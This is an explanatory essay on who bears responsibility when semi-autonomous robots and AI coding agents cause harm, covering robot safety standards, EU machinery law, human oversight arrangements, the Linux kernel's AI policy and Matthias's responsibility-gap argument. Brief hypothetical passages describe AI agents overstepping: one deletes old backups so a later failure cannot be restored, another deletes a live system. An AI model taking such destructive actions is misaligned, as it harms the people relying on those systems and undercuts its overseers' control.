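# Who Is Responsible for Semi-Autonomous AI in Industry: Programmers, Supervisors and Company Standards

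## What it means to make a person responsible for a machine's action

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out some of its actions itself, while a person sets its task and can approve, stop or correct it. In some factory robot cells, for example, software uses camera images to locate parts, and a robot arm picks them up. A newer kind is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as running code or making payments.

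When a semi-autonomous system does damage, companies usually look for responsibility among the people who built or configured it and those who were supervising it. A company standard, a written internal rule on who may build, approve, run or stop a system, often names these people in advance. But "responsible" has several meanings, and making an employee responsible in one sense does not settle whether they are responsible in the others.

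### Four meanings of one word

The usual way of separating the meanings of "responsibility" goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to AI systems.

Causal responsibility is the difference a person's actions made to the outcome. Porter and colleagues ask only that the person was *a* cause, not the main one. Under their test, an act was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. Many people involved with an industrial system would pass that test after an accident.

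Role responsibility means the duties attached to a person's job, which exist before anything goes wrong. A company can assign these duties well or badly. Porter and colleagues want each duty to be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable in practice, and compatible with the person's other duties. A driver's duty to take over an automated car instantly is not achievable, and an engineer whose deadline leaves no time to make the product safe has conflicting duties.

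Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty, and a firm can be liable for what its employees did. Answerability is narrower and more personal. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask them to explain and justify what happened. They are not necessarily to blame, because their explanation may be a good one.

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse stacks cartons on pallets with a suction gripper. The carton supplier switches to a glossier film and does not think it worth mentioning. An engineering manager notices the new cartons and knows the gripper may not hold them, but keeps the robot running because a test would take half a day. A carton slips and breaks a visiting driver's foot. The shift supervisor, whose job includes watching the robot and stopping it, was clearing a jam on the next line, as her instructions also required.

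The supplier bears little more than causal responsibility. The supervisor had role responsibility for stopping the arm. The company that runs the warehouse will probably be liable to the driver, because the law commonly makes an employer pay for its employees' negligence. The manager is answerable, so he has to explain himself. He is also among the causes, as anyone answerable must be on Porter and colleagues' account, but the supplier is a cause without being answerable. In a one-person workshop, where the owner programs the robot, watches it and pays for what it breaks, the owner would bear all four kinds of responsibility, which may be why everyday speech uses one word for them all.

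### Control, knowledge and the machine itself

The supervisor had a duty and did not perform it, but that does not settle whether anyone should blame her. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that she could practically have chosen not to contribute to the harm. The knowledge condition requires that she was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues require both conditions for answerability, and for blame they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care.

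The manager meets both the knowledge and control conditions, because he knew about the cartons and could have ordered the test. The supplier fails the knowledge condition, since nobody had told it about the gripper. The supervisor's instructions limited her control by requiring her to be in two places at once, so the fault lies at least partly with whoever wrote them. Often a person carries only part of the fault. There may also be harms for which blame seems due although nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

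Nobody in this story blames the robot, although it had a task and was a cause of the carton's fall. Legally, the robot cannot owe a duty or be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. A company is a legal person and can do both. The moral reason for not blaming the robot is more open to argument. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers point to a lack of consciousness, of understanding, or of the capacity to act for reasons of one's own.

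Neither reason is fixed. Legislatures created legal personality for companies and could extend it, and a system that weighs options and turns down some requests outwardly resembles, somewhat, something that chooses. However that debate ends, there are practical reasons to hold people responsible. A robot has no money to pay the driver and no conduct to regret. An inquiry that stopped at the robot would also excuse everyone who decided to build it, buy it and switch it on. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of "transferring" responsibility to an AI system gives people and firms a way to shed their own.

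### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

How much control a person has over a machine depends first on the role the company gives them. A shift supervisor in charge of a robot cell watches the cell, or a screen that shows its state, and stops it if something looks wrong. She does not approve each pick. She is called a "human on the loop" because the system acts unless she steps in.

A coding agent, which writes and edits software, often works under a stricter rule. An engineer reads each change the agent proposes, and the change enters the product only after the engineer's sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person. This arrangement is called having a human in the loop. If the person does nothing, the robot keeps moving, but the agent's change stays out of the product.

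Under full autonomy, or with the human out of the loop, nobody approves actions or stands ready to stop them. A coding agent works this way when its changes go live as soon as automated tests pass. For factories, *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025), published by the consulting firm BCG, describes production systems without a human in the loop that would also buy raw materials and arrange deliveries. It warns that several uncoordinated agents could reschedule at once, overload shared resources and set off a chain of delays.

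These labels describe a way of working, and changing a setting can move the same machine from one to another. The best evidence of this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the user must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening when needed. That seems right, but it also means that an engineer can move from in the loop to on the loop without a manager deciding it.

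*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Differences in who responded probably explain part of such a large drop in one month.

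Being in the loop does not guarantee much influence, either. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by what the person can contribute, and illustrate them with a route planner in a car:

- The planner offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. The driver can stop the process but cannot otherwise shape the result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring.
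- The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, so the person makes the last real choice (endpoint action).
- Driver and planner work the route out together, from when to leave to how many stops to make (involved interaction).

By this measure, an engineer who can only accept or reject a finished change has hardly more say than the supervisor with her stop button, though a company standard would describe the engineer as "in the loop" and the supervisor as "on the loop." An engineer who discusses the design with the agent and sends drafts back has far more say. But Chiodo and colleagues argue that while more frequent exchanges between person and machine make it easier to see how a result came about, they also make it harder to tell whose result it was.

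### The people around the machine

The supervisor and the engineer are only the nearest people. Behind each of them stand several others, some working for different firms.

| Party | Robot cell | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the AI system or model (EU law calls it the provider) | Maker of the arm's vision and control software | AI company that trains the model |
| Integrator: builds the component into a working installation | Firm that combines arm, gripper, sensors and guards | Consultancy or in-house team that connects the agent to the company's code and systems |
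| Programmer: configures what the system does | Person who writes the motion program and sets speed and force limits | Person who writes the agent's standing instructions, permissions and tests |
| Deployer: uses the system in its own work | Company that runs the factory | Company that owns the software |
| Supervisor: watches, approves or stops | Shift supervisor | Engineer who signs off changes |
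| Manager: sets targets, staffing and rules | Production manager | Head of engineering |

One person may hold two of these roles. In a small software firm, the same engineer may well write the agent's instructions and approve its work. In a factory, the programmer may work for the integrator and may have moved to another site long before anything goes wrong. Regulators and certification bodies also affect the outcome, though less directly. Porter and colleagues consider AI a severe case of what ethicists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a result that it is extremely hard to trace it fairly to any one of them.

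### Why companies settled on programmers and supervisors

Of the many people involved, companies usually held programmers and supervisors responsible, and they had sensible reasons. A company knows who these people are, can train them and give them written instructions, and can discipline those who ignore the instructions. It can control the developer of a model it buys only through a contract.

Earlier machines also made the choice reasonably fair. A conventional industrial robot repeats the movements in its program. If the arm swings to the wrong place, the likely explanations are an error in the program, a worn or broken part, or someone running the robot outside its limits. The programmer decided what the robot would do and could test it beforehand. The supervisor could learn what a normal cycle looked like and notice when the robot departed from it. So the people with the duty usually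 had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

Machine learning weakens that fit, because a trained system can reach a goal without full instructions for getting there. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG (Ransbotham, Kiron et al., 2025), contrasts tools, which a company owns and can expect to behave predictably, with workers, whom it has to manage through contracts, incentives and oversight. A company owns an AI agent as it owns a tool, but the agent's output is unpredictable enough to need the supervision a worker gets.

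Many companies have responded by relying more on the supervisor. Margery Connor, chief data and analytics officer at the oil company Chevron, told Ransbotham and colleagues that "we always have a human in the loop" to judge whether the output makes sense. Truist, an American bank, kept a human in the loop for some systems but not others, depending on the risk, according to its former head of generative AI.

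Rules may also name the supervisor because the person nearest the machine is often the easiest to sue, as Porter and colleagues note, and because a failure to step in is what onlookers see most readily in an accident. Such a rule suits everyone further up the chain, whether or not anybody wrote it for that purpose.

Companies are letting AI make decisions that staff used to make. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published by the accounting and consulting firm EY on 3 December 2026, presents a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders that EY conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of the leaders said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,102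 people by Ransbotham and colleagues, only 10% agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, and 35% expected it within three years. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the difference between 10% and 41% does not measure growth. More directly relevant to supervisors, only 65% of the leaders in EY's survey said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

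## How industry standards and company rules assign responsibility to staff

Many of a programmer's or shift supervisor's duties originate outside the company. A standards committee or legislature sets requirements for a machine, and the firms that build it pass instructions to the company that uses it, which turns them into rules for its staff. This process is easiest to follow with industrial robots, because their standards divide the work according to who does it.

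### From the robot maker to the factory floor

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025, its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because an arm with no gripper, program or workplace has no particular job yet. The manufacturer must make the design inherently safe, reduce the remaining risks, supply information for use and allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Part 2 covers the dangers of particular jobs, such as welding or laser cutting, according to the scope note in the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) catalogue.

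Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) covers the integrator's work, from designing the cell to dismantling it. It regulates the "robot application", which means the robot, its gripper and sensors, the supporting equipment, the task program and the workpieces. The programmer's motion program is therefore part of the application, as was the carton in the warehouse example. When the supplier changed the film, it changed part of the application, and an integrator who had assessed the cell with the old cartons would have had no way of knowing.

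Much of the 2025 edition turns implied duties into written ones. For example, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, such as a speed limit that the robot enforces on itself, while the new one requires more than 20 (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*). Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, adds that manufacturers must now explain to integrators how to apply the robot's speed limit when its base is moving. This matters for responsibility because it is hard to fault a firm for missing a duty that only careful readers could find.

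Standards like these are voluntary, but in Europe the law makes the handover of documents compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. For a robot cell, the documents pass like this:

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Integrator | Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions |
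| Integrator | Company that uses the cell | Declaration of conformity and instructions for use, covering the intended use, known ways of misusing the machine, remaining risks, and what to do after an accident or blockage |
| Company that uses the cell | Supervisor and operators | Whatever national law and the company's own rules require |

The manufacturer also keeps a technical file for at least ten years. National authorities can demand to see it, including the source code or programming logic if they need that to check the machine. The article on manufacturers' duties doesn't give the factory the same right, so a supervisor who wants to understand the machine has to rely on the manual.

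The instruction handbook under Part 2 covers commissioning and programming, abnormal and emergency situations, operating modes, remote interventions, cybersecurity and other topics. According to Nelson Shea, it should also contain training recommendations. She warns that many companies buy the equipment, integrate it themselves and wrongly assume that Part 2 does not apply to them. Its requirements apply to the integration, whoever carries it out. Similarly, the European Union's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that builds a machine for its own use. When a company does its own integration, the supervisor's colleagues therefore have to write her handbook.

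The ISO standard gives much less guidance for the period after the handover. ISO lists manufacturers, integrators and safety bodies as the groups for whom Part 2 is relevant, and places users, both employers and employees, among the "others" it can affect. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that ISO standards do not cover user-level requirements in detail, so experts from the United States and Canada wrote a third part for the American edition, covering operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices. According to The Robot Report, this part was approved on 7 October 2025, about seven weeks after the two ISO parts. The American standards for mobile robots have the same three-part structure, and ANSI lists a part on user responsibilities dated 2026.

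An American warehouse can therefore use a published text to write its supervisor's duties. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation largely leaves it to member states to protect people who install or use machines.

### What the designer leaves to the employee

The regulation also fixes the order in which a manufacturer must deal with a danger. First, it removes the hazard through design or reduces the risk as far as possible. Next, it adds protective measures, such as guards and sensors, against hazards it cannot remove. Finally, it informs users of the remaining risks and any training they need. Under this scheme, employees are responsible for watching out for the risks that remain after the engineers have done all they can.

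In the warehouse case, European Union rules shift some of the responsibility back to the integrator. They require manufacturers to take particular care that no piece held by a machine falls. Manufacturers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A manager who skips the half-day test of new packaging because there are orders to fill is behaving fairly predictably. So the integrator would also have to explain why the cell had no sensor to detect a slipping carton, or no barrier between the arm and visiting drivers.

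Several other requirements limit how much a manufacturer can expect of the person watching. Foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and cannot replace them. Under the ergonomics rules, designers are to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a pace of work set by the machine. A cell that is safe only while an attentive supervisor stands ready to press the stop button would have trouble meeting these requirements. Yet a company whose rules make her answer for every accident assumes that the cell's safety depends on her in this way.

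### Limits for machines that learn

Older machinery law could assume that a machine would behave next year as it did on delivery. The Machinery Regulation adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its list of definitions does not explain the phrase. It plainly fits a robot that goes on learning in the factory, but whether it fits one whose maker trained the software and then froze it before delivery is less clear. For the machines it does cover, the control system has to meet three conditions:

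- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays safe.

For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the operators nor the machine itself may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. The risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from how the machine is intended to evolve.

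These limits sensibly address part of the problem that learning creates for responsibility. Even if nobody wrote the robot's exact path, somebody decided how far the arm may reach and which tasks it may attempt, and that person can explain the decision. But the limits do not help much when the robot causes harm while staying within them, as when the arm dropped the carton while doing its defined task in its permitted space.

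The logging requirement applies only to software that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person near the arm, so it may not cover the software that chooses where to grip a carton. The records exist "exclusively" to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms. The regulation also requires a similar log of interventions and new versions of safety software, which runs for five years after each upload. Neither provision gives the supervisor or her employer a right to use the data to establish what happened.

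The duty to keep the machine correctable does not specify who should correct it. In most robot cells, the supervisor can stop the arm but cannot retrain it, so correcting it means calling the programmer or the integrator. For the requirement to work in practice, the company needs to know who will take that call, including during night shifts.

Learning components that perform a safety function also face stricter checks before sale, because an outside body must always test products in their category, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes a 2026 amendment that requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

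### A legal description of a supervisor

For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless pallet truck, the regulation also defines a supervisor as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery". The supervisor is on the loop, in the sense used earlier, and uses a "supervisory function", which the regulation defines as remote and "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information and can give the machine limited orders.

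The detail is in the requirements for that device. Where the machine needs a supervisory function:

- The information must give her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area.
- The device must alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require her to intervene.
- She may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
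- She may do these things only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Read literally, the fourth requirement would block a remote stop when a camera fails, which the legislators can hardly have wanted. Presumably the machine's own safeguards take over then. A separate provision requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself even while the supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles around it, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

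This job description is better than the one most supervisors have, because someone who can see the whole area, receives warnings and can stop the truck has a good part of the control and knowledge a person needs to be fairly blamed. But the section doesn't limit how many trucks she may supervise at once or set a minimum time between an alert and a collision. A fleet operator could give one person 40 screens to watch and still meet every requirement in the list.

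The regulation also places no duty on the supervisor, only on manufacturers, importers and distributors, who must supply machines that make supervision possible. The word "responsible" in her definition therefore creates a role, and her employer decides what it includes. The definition does not cover a shift supervisor at a fixed robot cell, because the provision applies only to mobile machines. Many supervisors of mobile machines will also have to wait for the improvements, because suppliers can keep selling products that they lawfully placed on the market before 20 January 2027.

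### Standards for the organisation

Robot standards cover a product, but other standards cover how an organisation manages itself and apply to coding agents as readily as to robots. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO/IEC (2023) designed it for organisations of any size or sector that provide or use AI systems. It requires them to set up and keep improving an AI management system, meaning a set of policies and processes for running AI.

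The compliance software vendor Sprinto says the standard requires clearly defined roles, paths for escalating problems, and periodic reviews. Human control should become closer and more continuous as the potential for harm grows. In an audit, the organisation must show who can intervene and how, and provide approvals, training and records as evidence that oversight takes place. It must also justify its choice between a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Sprinto sells help with such audits, so its description may emphasise what auditors want to see.

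On this description, each company has to decide for itself which staff are responsible. One company could require a senior engineer to approve everything a coding agent writes, while another could let automated tests approve small changes and have an engineer review a sample each week. Both could be certified if they had justified their arrangements and kept the records. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard meant to cover both hospitals and warehouses, but it means an outsider can learn very little from a certificate about whether a particular supervisor's job is workable.

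ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is a newer draft standard that focuses on oversight itself. ISO/IEC (2025) issued it in November 2025 for public comment until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC (2024) described the scope of an earlier version as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems, for all types of organisation and throughout a system's life. As guidance, it can recommend good practice but not require it.

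The European draft prEN 18229-3, from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, contains requirements as well as guidance and is part of a wider framework on trustworthy AI. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. As with robots, the firmer text applies mainly to suppliers, and the text for every organisation using a system is advice. A deployer still has to decide for itself which employee approves what.

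### What company rules look like

The clearest public rule for AI-written code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Thousands of programmers contribute to it, many as part of their jobs. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. The person who submits the change must add that line, review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

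The sign-off legally certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The signature therefore mainly concerns where the code came from. The duty to review the code is in the same list, but the signature doesn't show whether the submitter read every line or skimmed the summary. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* says the certificate is meant to ensure that a human is accountable for every patch, and the rule does achieve that.

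When an AI assistant finds a bug, the Linux kernel documentation requires it to try to create a reproducer, a small test that triggers the fault, unless the bug is trivial. In all but a few rare cases, the assistant must also write a fix, build it, and check that it works without adding new warnings. It must state anything it could not test, and it must never send a report itself. The person using it reviews the result and decides whether to submit it. Maintainers may ignore a report that lacks a reproducer. The documentation explains that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

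The version of the policy that shipped with Linux 7.0 told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model, and a companion document warned that omitting it might hinder acceptance of their work. In July 2026, the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was sure why the project wanted the information. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and wanted the policy to mention that. The "Assisted-by" section has since been removed from the policy page. The human sign-off was easier to keep because the project could explain its purpose and refuse a change without one.

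Amazon's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish what a company's rule is. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The report followed a series of outages in the company's online shop. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, and Tech Brew (2026) also reported that a spokesperson disputed the new review process.

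These accounts contradict each other, unless a manager proposed the rule and Amazon then dropped or narrowed it. The rule as reported requires a senior engineer to sign off, but the coverage does not describe what the engineer would have to check, or what would happen to someone who approved a faulty change or skipped the approval.

In its account of the outages, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon attributed the root cause to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. If so, a senior colleague who checked the code for AI mistakes would not have found the cause. To catch that kind of error, the reviewer would have to ask where the engineer got the idea for the change, which a sign-off box does not prompt them to do.

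### What a sign-off proves

These rules set out people's duties in advance and stop a company from discovering after an accident that nobody was in charge. The records help an investigator find the people who made the decisions. A duty is easier to perform, and to challenge as unreasonable, when it is written down than when only a manager knows it.

But BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of the robot standard, warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". In Europe, once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it can gain a presumption that its machine meets the legal requirements. That presumption does not cover whether a factory trained its supervisor or gave her time to watch. The annex to the 2025 edition also still matches the standard's clauses to the 2006 directive, which the EU repeals in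 January 2027.

The approval log is a company's internal equivalent of the certificate. Suppose two engineers each approve a 600-line change from a coding agent. The first spends an hour on it, runs the program and sends back two questions. The second has eleven more changes waiting, sees that the tests have passed, and clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. The log records a name, a time and an approval for each engineer, so an auditor would find evidence of human oversight in both cases.

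The second engineer may be careless. She may also be working under a rule that nobody could follow properly, because she has more changes to review than she has time for, or because the code is in a programming language she has never learned. Nobody can tell from the log which is true. As with the warehouse supervisor's impossible instructions, if she was asked to approve changes she could not properly review, the fault lies mostly with whoever assigned her the task. That person's name is probably not in the log.

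A company could collect better evidence by recording how long reviewers spend and how often they reject anything, and by checking whether they have the training the work requires. The kernel's reproducer is better still, because another person can run it and see the fault without trusting whoever signed. But it works only for faults that someone already suspects and can trigger on demand, and a reviewer's hardest job is to notice faults that nobody has thought to test for.

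## What programmers and integrators can answer for

A reviewer may miss a fault because even the system's builder could not have predicted it. How much a programmer can predict depends largely on whether they wrote the system's behaviour as rules, trained a model on examples, or built on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The integrator then has to fit the system into a workplace that may differ from the one where the programmer tested it.

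### From written rules to borrowed models

The palletising arm in the warehouse example could run on fixed rules. The programmer would specify where each carton arrives, how strong the gripper's suction is, what path the arm follows and at what pressure reading it stops. The programmer might never hear that the supplier had changed the film, but would know that the arm would not adapt to the change.

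In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias calls the programmer of conventional software a "coder", who controls the machine "in every single detail" and is rightly responsible for any misbehaviour. This overstates the coder's control. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, ran on conventional code and gave several patients massive overdoses. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching resource on computer ethics, treats safety as a property of the people and equipment together. For example, if someone had unplugged the camera in the treatment room, the operator could not see that a patient was in trouble. So even a coder could fail to foresee what a program would do in use, but once somebody had found the fault, they could identify the lines that caused it and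 change them.

A programmer who trains a model does not write its behavior line by line. To teach an arm where to grip, the programmer might collect images of cartons, mark which grips held, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's output matches the examples. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) explains why nobody can predict the result. The weights start as random numbers, the examples arrive in random batches, and training settles on one of many workable solutions rather than the single best one. Once the model is in use, the data it receives drifts away from its training data. Two programmers could train on the same images, get the same test score, and end up with arms that drop different cartons.

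The programmer still made decisions that people can ask about. If every training image showed matt cartons, that was a choice, or at least an oversight. The programmer also chose how confident the model must be before the arm attempts a pick instead of calling for help. Matthias discusses a similar choice in a system for finding lung cancer in biopsy images, which its designer deliberately made more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. He argues that it is unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew of the limitation beforehand. That seems right, but a patient frightened by a false alarm could still ask why the programmer chose to accept more of them, and the programmer would have an answer.

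The programmer of a coding agent usually writes its standing instructions, connects tools such as a database, and decides which tools the agent may use without asking, but does not train the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents and criminal responsibility, lists what can shape the agent's behaviour: the standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has generated, and whatever comes back from tools, other agents and the environment. The programmer fully controls only the standing instructions.

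Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. Suppose one agent, asked to free disk space, deletes some old backups. A week later, another agent runs a database update that fails, and there is no backup to restore. Both agents stayed within their permissions. According to *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), existing work on responsibility does not produce the records needed to trace harms like this, which come from combined behaviour rather than one identifiable decision.

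Permissions are the programmer's best tool for restricting an agent. Telling the agent never to delete backups makes deletion less likely, but giving it an account that cannot delete them prevents deletion unless it gains access to another account. The programmer also has to repeat the tests whenever the AI company changes the model, because the old results may not hold for the new version.

Between them, the programmer and the integrator usually keep these choices:

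| | Fixed rules | Trained model | Agent on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task limits | Each movement and its order | Working area, speed, force, permitted objects | Goal, standing instructions, available tools |
| Data | Measurements and settings | Training examples and their labels | Records the agent may read, but not the model's training data |
| Permissions | Which equipment the program can operate | The same, plus when the system may act on an uncertain result | Accounts, spending limits, actions that need sign-off |
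| Tests | Each rule, and some combinations | Success rates on chosen samples | Trial tasks, repeated after every change of model |
| Stop conditions | Sensor readings | Sensor readings, low confidence | Time and cost limits, blocked commands |
| What they cannot predict | Rare combinations of inputs and worn parts | Which untested inputs will cause errors | Which steps the agent will take and how they will combine |

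*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that when an agent deletes a live system, the deletion results from permissions someone defined, training someone designed and a deployment someone authorised. This is right, but those will often be three different people at two or more firms.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias concluded from this loss of control that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can justly be responsible. His argument goes roughly like this:

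1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With ordinary machines, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine departs from the description, the manufacturer is responsible.
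3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, under the influence of its surroundings, and nobody can fully inspect what it has learned. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict its behaviour.
4. The operator often cannot make up for this by watching. The machine may be too fast, it may have better information than she does, or it may work where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

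Matthias concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over a growing class of actions. People must either accept a responsibility gap or blame someone unjustly.

The second premise fits industrial practice well, since documents pass from robot maker to integrator to factory much as Matthias describes. The third is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, such as his example of a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker of an industrial robot can instead freeze the model before delivery, so that it does not change in use and normally treats identical images identically. The programmer still cannot inspect what the model has learned, though, and has not tested most of the images it will encounter. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* notes that some writers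 now attribute the problem to the opacity or complexity of AI systems, whether or not the systems are still learning.

The fifth premise is weaker than Matthias needs. Society may well need learning machines for planetary exploration, but a particular warehouse may not have needed one to stack cartons. If a fixed-rule robot would have done the job, the company chose the less predictable machine, and someone there can explain why.

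Matthias also accepts that harm could be nobody's fault before learning machines existed. He imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

Lawyers face a version of the same problem. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the law can usually allocate responsibility when either the user has a lot of control or the developer can foresee the harm. An agent that plans its own steps can reduce both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee harm. Product liability is a separate matter, because a firm may have to pay for harm even when nobody deserves blame.

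### Forty failures in a thousand

In a footnote, Matthias anticipated the objection that a builder can measure how often a machine fails without knowing what it will do on a given occasion. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimum, he wrote, the statistic is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

A recent factory trial can help test that claim. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as the company's most capable robot control model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apptronik humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. Another model kept track of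 the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind put the success rate at 96%.

At that rate, 1,000 attempts will produce about 40 failures. If the attempts are independent, the total will usually fall between 28 and 52. The builder can plan for that many failures but can't predict which attempts will fail.

Even the total is uncertain because, according to 凤凰网, DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 140 in 1,000. With 4,800 successes in 5,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 35 to 46. The total also depends on what counts as a success. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a container that needs five would come out right only about 82% of the time, assuming failures are independent. They may not be, since one batch of oily brackets could cause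 40 failures in a morning.

The rate also depends heavily on the job. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Whoever picks the task therefore strongly affects the failure rate, and in a factory that is more likely to be the integrator or the production manager than the developer.

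A known failure rate supports a duty to plan for failures. An integrator who knows only to expect 40 bad picks in 1,000 can still add a camera or a scale to check each container, make sure dropped brackets land somewhere harmless, and keep people away from the arm. If the check catches 95% of the failures, about two bad picks in every 1,000 attempts will still get through, so someone also has to decide what the assembly worker should do when they find a wrong part. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute and depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took.

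The 4% rate alone does not justify blaming anyone for a particular failure. If attempt 707 fails and the check misses it, the programmer still did nothing different on that attempt than on attempt 706. If she deserves blame for 707 merely because she knew the rate, she deserves it equally for every failure that the check caught.

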